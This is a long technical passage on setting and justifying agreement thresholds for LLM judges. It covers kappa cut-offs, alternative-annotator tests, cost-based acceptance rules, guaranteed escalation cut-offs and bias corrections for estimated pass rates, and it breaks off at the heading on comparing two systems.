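Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the one example in their paper. They did not say which label was good enough for any purpose. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland prints both sets of labels and warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

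Evaluators of LLM judges still use labels such as "substantial" and "moderate" to describe agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini and 0.68 for Qwen (both "substantial"), and 0.56 for Kimi ("moderate"). But kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the seven criteria, so an overall label is a poor guide to which criteria a judge can grade.

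The fictional judge's kappa of 0.50 is "moderate". With only 100 labels, its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.68, or from "fair" to "substantial".

### Cut-offs of 0.6, 0.8 and 80% agreement

Later papers use boundaries like these as pass marks. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a kappa of at least 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement between human annotators. It attributes this standard to a 2012 article by McHugh and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe models' errors are, gives 0.6 as the typical target for high-stakes evaluation. Both present 0.6 as a convention rather than deriving it from the consequences of a wrong verdict.

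Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs have more reasoning behind them. They apply to his alpha, an agreement coefficient for any number of raters that is usually close to kappa when there are two raters and binary labels. He advised researchers who classify texts to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and to set the requirement according to how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. The fictional judge's alpha is 0.49, which is too low even for tentative conclusions.

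A cut-off of 80% raw agreement is easier to explain but harder to defend. It matches the MT-Bench result, in which strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that result covers one set of comparisons. In an artificial example from Bland, two observers each agree with a third on 80 of 100 subjects, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.37 for one and zero for the other, who answers "no" every time.

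The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 across the ten studies that reported kappa. The study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80, so its judge would meet a threshold of 80% raw agreement but narrowly miss a kappa threshold of 0.6.

### The same cut-off on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of response pairs. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs with one objectively correct response, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Applying common cut-offs to their published results shows how much the benchmark matters:

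| Cut-off | Judges that meet it on MT-Bench | On JudgeBench | On RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 80% | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Kappa of 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| Kappa of 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Kappa of 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

A team that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would reject all 21 judges on MT-Bench and accept all 21 on RewardBench. The judges' ranking also changes between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B has the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench (0.465) but the second-lowest on JudgeBench (0.283). By the published kappas, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

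Some of the reordering is probably noise, because judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while the standard error of one kappa at that sample size is about 0.016. But noise can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B are 0.02 apart on MT-Bench and 0.59 apart on JudgeBench. Passing a preference benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise correct answers.

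### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, but this is inconsistent with the chance agreement they give. They attribute the gap to the benchmark's balanced labels (A, B or tie), which they say put chance agreement at about one third. Kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require a chance agreement of 0.71, which balanced labels cannot produce.

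The treatment of ties probably explains this. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. Norman and colleagues do not mention excluding these pairs from kappa, and their reference to three labels suggests that they included them. If people called 19% of the pairs ties and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the other pairs would give a kappa of 0.48 on the full set.

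RewardBench has no ties, and its figures are consistent with this explanation. When the correct answer is A as often as B, kappa should be about 2 × accuracy − 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro this gives 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

The gap of 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench therefore probably reflects both a correction for chance and a change in the items counted. On the untied pairs alone, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.70. The 20 judges with at least 80% agreement would all have a kappa of about 0.6 or more, so the number that meet this cut-off could change from 0 to 20 depending only on how ties are treated.

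### A minimum protocol without a minimum score

From their results, Norman and colleagues derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report position bias, the distance between 0.5 and the share of trials won by the first response.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with the temperature at 0 and caching off.
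4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If agreement between repeated runs exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

The last step addresses the combination of high repeat agreement and position bias, which Norman and colleagues found in two judges. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat agreement of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. A judge that always picks the first response would have perfect repeat agreement but be useless. Norman and colleagues do not justify the values 0.95 and 0.10, and position bias can also be harmful in a judge with lower repeat agreement.

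The protocol sets no minimum kappa, which is sensible because kappa varied so much between benchmarks. A judge that grades one answer at a time has no first and second response, so steps 2 and 5 would need an equivalent, such as changing the order of the permitted verdicts. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven judges, so a team that uses reasoning should repeat the tests with it on.

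### Limits on ECE and the Brier score

The protocol also leaves out calibration. Norman and colleagues say that ECE and the Brier score require token probabilities, which most of the providers in their study do not expose. This rules out one method, but calibration can still be tested without token probabilities. Subramanian computed both measures for commercial judges from numerical probabilities in the judges' responses.

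A universal limit on ECE would have the same weaknesses as a universal kappa threshold. Suppose a team accepts only judges with an ECE of at most 0.05. On 100 labels, a perfectly calibrated judge that returned the fictional judge's probabilities would fail about half the time by chance, while a judge that is always certain and right 97% of the time would usually pass. A limit on ECE means little unless the team also fixes the test conditions, and a limit on the Brier score would have to depend on the base rate as well.

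### Kappa changes with the base rate

Bland gives a formula for how kappa depends on the base rate when two raters each have the same probability q of being right on every item, independently of each other:

kappa = b(1 − b) / [q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² + b(1 − b)]

where b is the base rate. For raters who are right 90% or 95% of the time, it gives:

| Base rate | Kappa if both are 90% right | Kappa if both are 95% right |
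|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The raters' agreement in the last column falls from "almost perfect" to "slight", although they make no more mistakes. Adding failures to a validation set where most items pass will usually raise kappa above the judge's value in real use.

A skewed base rate makes it harder for a judge to improve on a constant verdict, and kappa reflects this. If the fictional judge kept its sensitivity and specificity while the base rate rose to 98%, its accuracy would rise from 0.76 to 0.92, but its kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.19. The low kappa is a fair warning, because a judge that passed every item would be 98% accurate. This supports using kappa to compare judges on the same items, but not using one cut-off for data sets with different base rates.

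### Several coefficients can be one number

Papers on judges often report several agreement coefficients, which can look like independent confirmation. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal on binary verdicts. Spearman's rho, for instance, is Pearson's r computed on ranks. When there are only two possible values, ranking just relabels them, which does not affect the correlation.

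For the fictional judge, all five equal

(50 × 26 − 4 × 20) / √(54 × 46 × 70 × 30) = 0.53

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are equal for pass/fail verdicts, so a team that requires both to be at least 0.5 has set only one requirement. Kappa is slightly lower than their shared value, at 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that kappa can never exceed this value in absolute terms, and that the two are equal only when the judge and the humans pass the same share of items. The gap here arises because the judge passes 70% of items and people pass 54%.

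The equality does not hold for scores with three or more values, where the coefficients measure different things. Even then, the results of Judge's Verdict show that a second requirement may add nothing in practice.

### The alternative annotator test

A relative standard avoids choosing a minimum kappa by comparing the judge with people who did the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test (the alt-test for short) works as follows:

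1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a tolerance.
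5. Repeat for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people label 100 items as pass or fail, and the team leaves out the first person's labels to compare them with the judge's. An item separates the judge from this person only if their verdicts differ and the other two people agree. Say the other two side with the judge on 8 such items and with the person on 14. The remaining 78 items are ties, which count for both, so the rates are 0.86 for the judge and 0.92 for the person. The judge is behind by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.047. It wins with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with 0.1.

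The result therefore depends heavily on the tolerance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a judge saves more money when it replaces more expensive people. They also report that nearly all the judges they examined passed with a tolerance above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. That range shows where the test separates those judges, but not whether a shortfall of 0.2 is harmless. Teams often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences, and in those cases the tolerance may need to be smaller for experts than for other annotators. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes.

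They tested six models on ten data sets. With a plain prompt, none passed on their MT-Bench data, even with the tolerance used for expert annotators. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, matching the majority label 68% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result shows that LLM judges can fail even on a benchmark known for high agreement between judges and people.

### A judge that passes everything can pass the alt-test

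The alt-test does not correct for chance agreement. Suppose that 90 of 100 items should pass and that three experts are each right 90% of the time, independently. A judge that passes everything is also right 90% of the time. When one expert is left out, the other two agree with the judge over that expert on about 7 items on average, and with that expert over the judge on about 7. The judge does as well as each expert, so with a tolerance of 0.2 it would almost always pass the test, although its kappa is zero.

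Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. For one property, consistency, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5. Mistral 7B was the only judge that gave a similar share of 5s and the only one that did well on this property. It matched or beat an annotator at a rate of 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other judges, yet its correlation with people over all four properties was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels and testing each property separately.

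A successor to the test handles the invented case better. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, compare agreement within two panels. They resample the items many times, draw three human labels for each, and compute Krippendorff's alpha. They then replace one of the three labels with the judge's and compute alpha again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a margin:

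margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

In the example, the three experts have an alpha of about 0.39, so the margin is 0.06. Replacing one expert with the judge that passes everything lowers alpha to about 0.15, so the judge clearly fails the test. Unlike the alt-test, this test also works when different people label different items.

Omar and colleagues justified the factor of 0.1 by simulating judges whose true accuracy they controlled. With 200 items and four possible labels, this factor accepted 98% of the judges that were better than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. Binary labels need more items.

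On real data, 18 models with step-by-step prompts passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. One data set, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### Accepting judges that resemble people

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a different relative standard. They had 54 judges and three human experts score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, a value they take from a convention that calls it "very strong". They then compute

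z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − human mean kappa) / human standard deviation

and call the judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1. The average kappa between the humans was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 23 were human-like. Another four had a z above 1, and Han and colleagues put these "super-consistent" judges in the top tier as well.

All 18 judges that failed the correlation step had a z below −2, so they would have failed the second step anyway. The limit of 1 for z did affect the outcome, since a limit of 0.5 would have put 18 judges in the top tier and the usual statistical limit of 1.96 would have put 33 there. Han and colleagues chose 1 because they wanted judges that resemble typical annotators, not merely ones that aren't statistical outliers.

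The published z values don't match the formula with a fixed human mean of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that mean, but its z is +0.61. In the published values, a z of zero corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Han and colleagues say that the human figures change with the judge in the group, which may be part of the reason. A judge's kappa alone therefore doesn't determine whether it passes. Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

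### How the annotators set the bar

A standard based on human spread depends heavily on who the humans are. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. The weighted kappas (which give partial credit for near misses) of the three pairs were 0.29, 0.38 and 0.75. Most of the disagreement came from three answers on a point that the regulations did not cover. The kappas have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the Judge's Verdict rule would accept any judge with a kappa between 0.27 and 0.67. If the pairs had instead scored 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the accepted range would be only 0.016 wide, and almost every judge would fall outside it.

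Weak annotators can also let a judge pass the alt-test, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, when agreement is low, to use more items and a tolerance below 0.1. In the simulations of Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed the newer test when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was higher. They recommend using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. These safeguards can detect disagreement among annotators but not mistakes that all of them make.

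Judges that are better than the annotators create the opposite problem. Suppose half of the items deserve a pass and each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. Two annotators would have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, while a perfect judge would have 0.80 with each of them. A rule that accepts only judges with a kappa close to 0.64 would reject the perfect judge. A fixed cut-off has a related weakness, because the highest expected kappa for any judge depends on the annotators' accuracy. It is 0.80 with these annotators, but only 0.70 with annotators who are right 85% of the time.

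For this reason, Omar and colleagues test only whether adding the judge lowers agreement. It raised agreement in 49 of the 71 combinations that passed. Han and colleagues are more cautious about judges that agree with people more than people agree with one another. Such a judge may be more reliable, or it may be ignoring reasons for legitimate disagreement, and they say their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. Data with known answers can, and the labelled photographs support the first explanation for that task, but no such check exists for questions of taste.

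### Arguing from the use instead

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) accept a judge whose kappa would fail most conventional cut-offs. Their benchmark tests whether an assistant acts on needs a user has implied but not stated. The judge, GPT-5.4, grades the replies as pass, partial or fail. Its weighted kappa was 0.50 over 258 ratings by 17 people. On the 45 items with at least three ratings, it was 0.59 against the majority rating, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.79.

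Harfi and colleagues argue that their judge, GPT-5.4, is reliable enough for ranking models but only moderately reliable on single replies. Each model's score covers about 624 replies, so random grading errors largely cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that favour one model, which was a concern because GPT-5.4 was grading GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 regrade seven models on 50 of the 198 dialogues. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges on the hardest of the three kinds of test, which was offering something useful after the user has finished the task. Its lead over the next model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi.

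The argument therefore holds for who came first, but not for the size of the lead. For the human check, Harfi and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude raters whose kappa with the judge was below 0.10, and they excluded one. This weakens the check, because removing people for disagreeing with the judge tends to raise the measured agreement.

*ERRORQUAKE* defends an even lower figure in a similar way. Its two judges had a weighted kappa of 0.29 or 0.37, depending on the weights, but the study uses the average of their scores over thousands of records. Averaging reduces random disagreement, but it helps less with the systematic disagreement the study reports on wordy, hedged answers, which would not cancel out with more answers of that kind.

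A team that only wanted to rank systems could make the same case for the fictional judge, whose kappa is also 0.50. It would have to show that the judge is about equally lenient towards every system, since a system whose bad answers look convincing would gain more from that leniency. The team could not make the same case for using the judge to block individual bad replies, because the judge passes 20 of the 46 items that should fail.

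## Thresholds derived from how the judge will be used

A team that knows how much harm its judge's mistakes cause can calculate a threshold instead of using someone else's. The calculation depends on whether the team wants to act on single verdicts, estimate an overall pass rate or compare two systems. A judge that is good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

### Accepting single verdicts without review

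Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 20 (in any unit) and that a human review costs 2 and always finds the right answer. Accepting a verdict without review is cheaper when

(1 − verdict confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a review

With these costs, the confidence has to exceed 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. If a review costs 4 instead of 2, the cut-off drops to 0.8. If a review costs 2 but reviewers are wrong on 5% of items, each review costs 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 on average, and the cut-off is 0.85. According to do Rosario and Atef, the theory behind such rules, known as the reject option, goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow.

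The fictional judge states a confidence of 0.95 for 60 verdicts, so the rule accepts all of them. But the 40 passes in this group are right only 85% of the time. Accepting one costs 0.15 × 20 = 3 on average, which is more than a review. For the whole set of 100 items, the costs are:

| Policy | Errors | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Review every item | 0 | 200 | 200 |
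| Accept passes and fails at 0.95 confidence | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Accept only the fails at 0.95 confidence | 0 | 160 | 160 |

If the stated confidence were correct, the third policy would cost 140. It actually costs as much as reviewing everything, so the judge saves nothing. Verdict confidence hides the loss on the passes, because all 60 verdicts together are right 90% of the time, exactly the break-even point. (With only six errors among the 40 passes, their true error rate could still be below 10%.)

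The two kinds of error often have different costs, and the team then needs pass probabilities instead of verdict confidence. Suppose that a false pass costs 20, a false fail costs 4 and a review still costs 2. For an item with pass probability p:

- Pass it without review if (1 − p) × 20 < 2, so p is above 0.9.
- Fail it without review if p × 4 < 2, so p is below 0.5.
- Review it otherwise.

In the fictional judge's groups at 0.25 and 0.55, 40% of the items deserve a pass, so failing them all would cost 1.6 per item, less than a review. Overruling the judge's pass is therefore the cheapest action for the ten items at 0.55. If no review is possible, the team should pass an item only when p exceeds 20 / (20 + 4) = 0.83. The usual cut at 0.5 minimises cost only when both errors cost the same.

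### Why calibration near the cut-off matters most

A miscalibrated probability raises the cost only if it puts an item on the wrong side of a cut-off. With the original costs of 20 and 2, the fictional judge's calibration errors at 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75 do not raise the cost, because those items go to review anyway. These three groups contribute more than half of its ECE of 0.110.

One partial repair lowers the pass probability of the 0.95 group to 0.85 and changes nothing else. ECE falls to 0.070, and the total cost falls from 200 to 160 because the 40 passes now go to review. A second partial repair corrects the other four groups and leaves the 0.95 group alone. ECE falls further, to 0.040, but the cost stays at 200, so a team that chose between the repairs by ECE would pick the one that doesn't reduce the cost.

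Where calibration matters also depends on the costs. If a review cost 4, the cut-off would be 0.8, and the overconfidence at 0.95 would be harmless because the actual accuracy there, 0.85, is still above the cut-off. So the useful test for this application is whether verdicts just above the cut-off are right often enough, and a team with few labels should use many of them on those verdicts.

The decision model that do Rosario and Atef tested on 495 claims shows the same problem in real data. Its ECE was 0.099 with ten equal-count bins, but the widest gap was in a bin where the average support probability was 0.05 and 29% of the claims were supported. The model's "unsupported" verdicts in that bin had an average confidence of 0.95, but only 71% of them were right. If each error costs 20, accepting one of these verdicts would cost 5.8 on average.

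### Setting the cut-off with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a method that works even if the judge's confidence is miscalibrated, because it uses human labels to find the cut-off. The team chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the judge on a set of human-labelled items and record each verdict and its confidence.
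2. Start with a very high cut-off. Count the verdicts that reach it and how many of them disagree with the human label.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate: the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with a probability of at least 10%.
4. If the bound is at most 10%, lower the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.
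5. On new items, accept verdicts that reach the cut-off. Send the others to a stronger judge or a person.

If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that the accepted verdicts will meet the target. Step 3 leaves a margin for bad luck in the labelled sample. Because the team tests the cut-offs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it doesn't have to correct for testing several.

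At a cut-off of 0.95, the fictional judge has 60 verdicts with 6 disagreements. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is 17%, so the judge misses the 90% agreement target but would meet a target of 80%. The next cut-off, 0.75, accepts 90 verdicts with 18 disagreements, which is 20% before any margin is added, so the search for an 80% target would stop at 0.95. The team could then accept 60% of the verdicts with a guarantee of 80% agreement. Establishing 90% agreement at this level of risk requires at least 22 accepted verdicts, even if none of them are disagreements.

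The guarantee requires the labelled items to come from the same source as the new ones. "Agreement" means agreement with the majority of human annotators where there are several, so a verdict that repeats an error most of them made still counts as agreement. Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to rise as the cut-off falls. If it doesn't, the search may stop early and accept fewer verdicts than it safely could.

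The guarantee also covers accepted verdicts on average, so it may not hold for passes and fails separately. A 90% guarantee on the fictional judge's 60 confident verdicts could hold even if only 85% of the passes among them were correct, which is too low for the cost rule. If false passes are the more harmful error, a team should run the procedure on passes alone.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three judges: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge handles only the items that the cheaper ones left, and each has its own cut-off and a third of the permitted risk. They used 500 labels to set the cut-offs and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

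| Method | Summaries: verdicts accepted | Summaries: runs that met 90% | Chat: verdicts accepted | Chat: runs that met 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, cut-off with no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the full method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost never met the target on the chat data. Choosing the lowest cut-off that met the target on the labelled items worked only about half the time, as expected without an allowance for chance. The full method met the target at the guaranteed rate of 90%. It also did so when Jung and colleagues set the cut-offs on some chatbots' outputs and tested them on other chatbots' outputs, although this is only one kind of change in the data.

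These judges are old, but the statistical argument does not depend on the model. A better judge or a better confidence score changes the share of verdicts that the method can accept. Jung and colleagues got their confidence scores by showing the judge example choices from several simulated annotators and averaging the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on the summaries, this gave an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.196 for ordinary token probabilities.

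The accepted items are not a representative sample. On the chat data, an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on accepted items, compared with 82% on the rest. A win rate computed only from accepted verdicts would therefore measure performance on the easier comparisons.

### Random escalation did about as well as confidence

Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification, studied a two-model cascade on their 495 claims. The cheap decision model and the frontier LLM, nearly tied on balanced accuracy (73.3% and 73.8%), made different errors. On 41 claims only the cheap model was right, on 34 only the frontier model was, and on 66 both were wrong. The published rates imply these figures per 1,000 claims:

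| | Decision model | Frontier LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the judge | $0.05 | $8.93 |
| Unsupported claims approved | 93 | 57 |
| Supported claims rejected | 109 | 160 |

The frontier model prevents 36 false approvals, but it adds 51 false rejections and costs $8.88 more. If a false rejection costs $1, the frontier model is worth using only when a false approval costs more than about $1.63, as it would in many products that display verified answers. If both errors cost the same, the cheap model is the better choice, even though it approves more unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy is not enough to choose between the models because it gives the two error rates fixed, equal weights.

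The cascade keeps the cheap model's verdict if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the claim to the frontier model. Escalating about 30% of the claims gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at a cost of $2.92 per 1,000 claims, a third of the frontier model's price. But escalating 31% of the claims at random gave 73.4% for $2.81, and the sample was too small to distinguish either result from the frontier model's. Most of the saving therefore came from sending fewer claims to the frontier model, regardless of which claims were sent.

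Escalation by confidence scored higher than random escalation at all six budgets tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points. Only one difference was clearly outside the range of the random draws, and it was at the budget that looked best on the same data. Confidence probably helps, but 495 claims are too few to confirm it. If the cascade had escalated exactly the claims the cheap model got wrong, it would have reached 82.9%, so escalating by confidence achieved little of the possible gain.

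The cascade also approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 23.2% for the cheap model and 14.1% for the frontier model. Do Rosario and Atef chose their cut-off to maximise balanced accuracy. A team that cares mainly about false approvals should instead choose its cut-off by the false-approval rate.

They also measured how much a cascade's score improves when the same data are used to choose and test the cut-off. Balanced accuracy was 75.8% that way, compared with 74.1% when each claim's cut-off came from other claims. The 1.72-point difference comes entirely from choosing the cut-off on the test data, and it is larger than the gap between the two models. The choice of cut-off was also unstable. Over 1,000 fits on different parts of the data, the procedure chose a confidence of 0.80 in 669 cases, which would escalate 17% of the claims, and the highest available value in 253, which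 would escalate 65%.

### Estimating an overall pass rate

A team that wants only the share of outputs that deserve a pass can tolerate many wrong verdicts if it knows how often each kind of error occurs. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes

raw pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The bias is the difference between this and θ:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

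For the fictional judge, false passes add 0.20 and false fails subtract 0.04, so a true pass rate (θ) of 0.54 becomes a raw pass rate of 0.70. The bias changes with θ. It disappears when θ is about 0.85, and above that the same lenient judge understates quality. A system with a true pass rate of 0.95 would get a raw pass rate of 0.90.

Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which brings 0.70 back to 0.54. The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues derive an interval from this approximate variance:

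variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_fail + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m_pass] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here r is the raw pass rate on n new items, and m_fail and m_pass are the numbers of labelled items that truly fail and pass. For small samples, the method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group and shifts the centre slightly.

Suppose the fictional judge passes 700 of 1,000 new items. With its 100 labels, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 0.37 to 0.71. About two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only 46 failing items. Judging more items would barely narrow the interval, which would still be 0.32 wide with an unlimited number.

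Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 makes the interval so wide. This quantity is 0.49 for the fictional judge, so the division roughly doubles every error in the numerator.

### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval on the true pass rate narrower than 0.1. It assumes a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, a raw pass rate of 0.3, unlimited judged items, and equal numbers of passing and failing labels. The interval is unusually narrow in this case because a raw rate of 0.3 corrects to a true pass rate of zero, and the interval is cut off at zero. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels, and reaching 0.1 takes roughly 360. With a true pass rate of 0.5, 200 labels give a width of 0.18, and reaching 0.1 takes about 650. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for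 the better of two replies, their intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

A team can get more from its labels by carefully choosing how to split them between passing and failing items. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, estimating the judge's error rate on each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

The correction works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new items as on the labelled ones, the human labels are correct, and the judge does better than chance. The first condition can fail if, for example, the new answers are longer and the judge rates long answers more highly.

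Sometimes the fictional team would do better to ignore the judge. If it drew its 100 labelled items at random from the outputs it wants to evaluate, the labels alone give a pass rate of 0.54 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.64. This is much narrower than the corrected interval, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the fact that 54% of them are passes.

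Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. With many labels, unlimited judged items, and equal sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity and specificity must both be above about 0.85 for the corrected judge to do better at even one pass rate. At 0.90, it does better when the true pass rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

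### Prediction-powered estimation

If the labelled items are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, prediction-powered estimation makes better use of them. It starts from the judge's average on the new items and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled ones. Divekar and Majumder use a version with a weight λ on the judge:

estimate = λ × judge's average on new items + average of (human label − λ × judge's verdict) on labelled items

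With λ = 0 this is the human-labelled pass rate, and with λ = 1 it applies the full adjustment: 0.70 + (0.54 − 0.70) = 0.54. The weight that minimises the variance grows with the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the fictional judge with 1,000 new items it is 0.53. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
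| Human labels alone | 0.54 | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.62 |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but the estimate is wrong. The prediction-powered interval is about as narrow as one from 135 human labels, so the 1,000 judged items add about as much precision as 35 more human labels.

That benefit is limited, because even with unlimited judged items, m labels become worth at most m / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's output and the labels. The fictional judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.53, so its 100 labels are worth at most about 140. Its pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.62, which raises the limit to about 163. Averaging the probabilities is therefore better here than averaging the verdicts. The probabilities are miscalibrated, but the labelled items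 correct their average error.

*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small benefit with a Bayesian model that treats the judge's verdicts as noisy observations of the human labels. One quantity it estimated was how often a question-answering system either answered correctly when it had retrieved the right documents or declined to answer when it had not. With 200 human-labelled items, the 95% interval for this rate was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 items labelled by GPT-4o-mini narrowed it only to 0.080, about as much as 75 more human labels would, and hardly changed the average error.

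Von Däniken and colleagues attribute this to the judge's false positives. It accepted 43% of the system's wrong answers. Another judge might be much more useful, but a team can estimate the limit on a judge's usefulness from its own labelled items before paying for thousands of verdicts.

Divekar and Majumder report a larger gain with fewer human labels. They estimated the share of relevant results among the top four for each search query. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points, and adding 300 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.45. Using 3,000 or 60,000 judged queries did not reduce the error further.

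Prediction-powered estimation fails if the labelled items have a different base rate from the new ones. Suppose the fictional team applied its old adjustment of −0.16 to a system with a true pass rate of 0.90. The judge would pass 88% of outputs, and the estimate with λ = 1 would be 0.72. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 0.90 if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. So prediction-powered estimation is better when the labels are drawn at random from the current outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer when the labelled set is older and has a different base rate.

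### Comparing two systems

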